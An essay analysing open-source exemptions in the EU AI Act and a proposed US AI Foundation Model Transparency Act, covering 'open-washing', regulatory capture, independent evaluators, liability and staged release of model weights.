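The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models a reason to publish them. If they release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. As Xataka notes, open models lose the exemption when they pose "a systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, so the exemption does little for the strongest open models.

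In "Rethinking Open Source Generative AI" (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse assessed more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 aspects of openness, from training data to licences. Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about their training data. The two researchers call this "open-washing", and warn against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. Their survey doesn't show that the AI Act caused the mislabelling. Developers also like the "open source" label for marketing, and some risk copyright lawsuits if they describe their data.

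The European Commission has since narrowed the loophole. Its guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, or restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. Llama's licence therefore disqualifies it, though Meta has long promoted Llama as open source. So regulators can resist a misleading label, but the Commission issued this clarification about a year after the Act became law, and guidelines don't bind the courts.

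An American bill has the same problem in a simpler form. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8094, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write rules requiring companies to disclose the training data, test results, known risks and computing power of large general-purpose models. The bill exempts "a fully open-source model" but does not define that term, although it defines 11 others.

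ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* points out that definitions of full openness vary. If an Apache 2.0 licence were enough to make a model "fully open-source", OpenAI would not have to describe the unpublished data behind gpt-oss-120b. If the term also required information about the data, the exemption would go to developers who had already disclosed much of what the bill would require. The FTC would probably have to choose between these readings, and the bill directs it to consult the companies it will regulate when it writes the rules.

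Some developers were involved before that stage. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, Representative Don Beyer, the lead sponsor, described "lots of conversations with all these foundation models", presumably meaning their makers. These conversations show how hard it is to write even a disclosure bill without the industry's help, though holding them was sensible and nothing suggests that the developers asked for the vague exemption.

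Unlike the European exemption, this one also makes no exception for dangerous models. The bill covers models that someone could easily modify to do well at tasks that threaten public safety, but a fully open model that fits this description would be exempt.

Other parts of the bill are better protected against evasion. A developer can't escape the bill's requirements by adding safeguards that hide a model's dangerous abilities from users. It may redact material for security reasons if it briefly justifies each redaction, but the permitted reasons don't include protecting trade secrets. The bill also mistakenly lets the FTC update a "number of monthly output instances" in a test that contains no such number, probably because the phrase survived from an earlier draft.

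As of late August, LegiScan's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill after it went to committee on 26 March. In September, four senators announced a separate transparency bill that the FTC would also enforce, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026).

Both exemptions relieve companies only of paperwork. Under a mandate, companies would have a far larger financial reason to seek a loose definition of "open", because it would let them comply cheaply.

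### Other ways to limit capture

Public money could pay for evaluators who don't depend on the companies they examine. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House draft of June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years. That is about $8.3 million a month, less than the $11.8 million a month METR recently raised from donors. A national government could easily afford this, but it might not be enough to outbid AI companies for engineers. Congress could also cut the budget if the industry complained.

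The same draft would still have required large developers to hire private, licensed auditors every six months. Anthropic's own draft bill would also let laboratories pay evaluators listed on a government registry, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Both plans save taxpayers money, but they still give auditors a reason to please the developers who pay them. The House draft was later split into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

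Liability does not require a new agency. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want AI companies to have a duty of care, which generally means they must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Judges and juries would decide what was reasonable case by case, so companies would have fewer technical rules to help write, though they could still lobby for caps on damages.

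Under liability, victims have to wait until harm occurs and then prove what caused it, and developers need lawyers and insurance. Insurance could burden a small developer more than a safety report would. Liability also deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. A developer worth $1 billion that contributes to a $50 billion disaster can pay for only a fiftieth of it.

Liability and a release mandate would also conflict. A company that had to publish its weights would reasonably ask not to be sued for what strangers did with them. If Congress agreed, victims might have nobody to sue except an attacker they couldn't find. If it refused, companies would have a strong reason to keep their best models off the market.

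Legislators who mainly want inspection could require companies to let researchers work on the weights in a secure facility. EU law similarly requires very large social media platforms to give data to researchers approved by national regulators. An AI law could copy this so that companies didn't choose their own critics. Somebody would have to pay for the facility, its security and a lot of computing time, and companies would still lobby over who qualified. If a researcher approved by mistake copied the weights, the consequences could be serious, but the regulator could at least withdraw access from everyone else.

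Access could also widen in steps. Thinking Machines, the American laboratory led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposes in "A Safe Path to Open Weights" to start with monitored access through an API and move towards full release only as the evidence supports it. SmarterX, a company that writes about AI for businesses, calls this the middle ground. Users would wait longer for the weights, and whoever judged the evidence would decide when competitors got them. If the developer were the judge, it could keep delaying release by asking for more tests.

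Evaluators, liability and research access would leave the developer in control of who sells the model. Only publication under a licence that allows commercial use would let a new company use the developer's own weights to compete with it.
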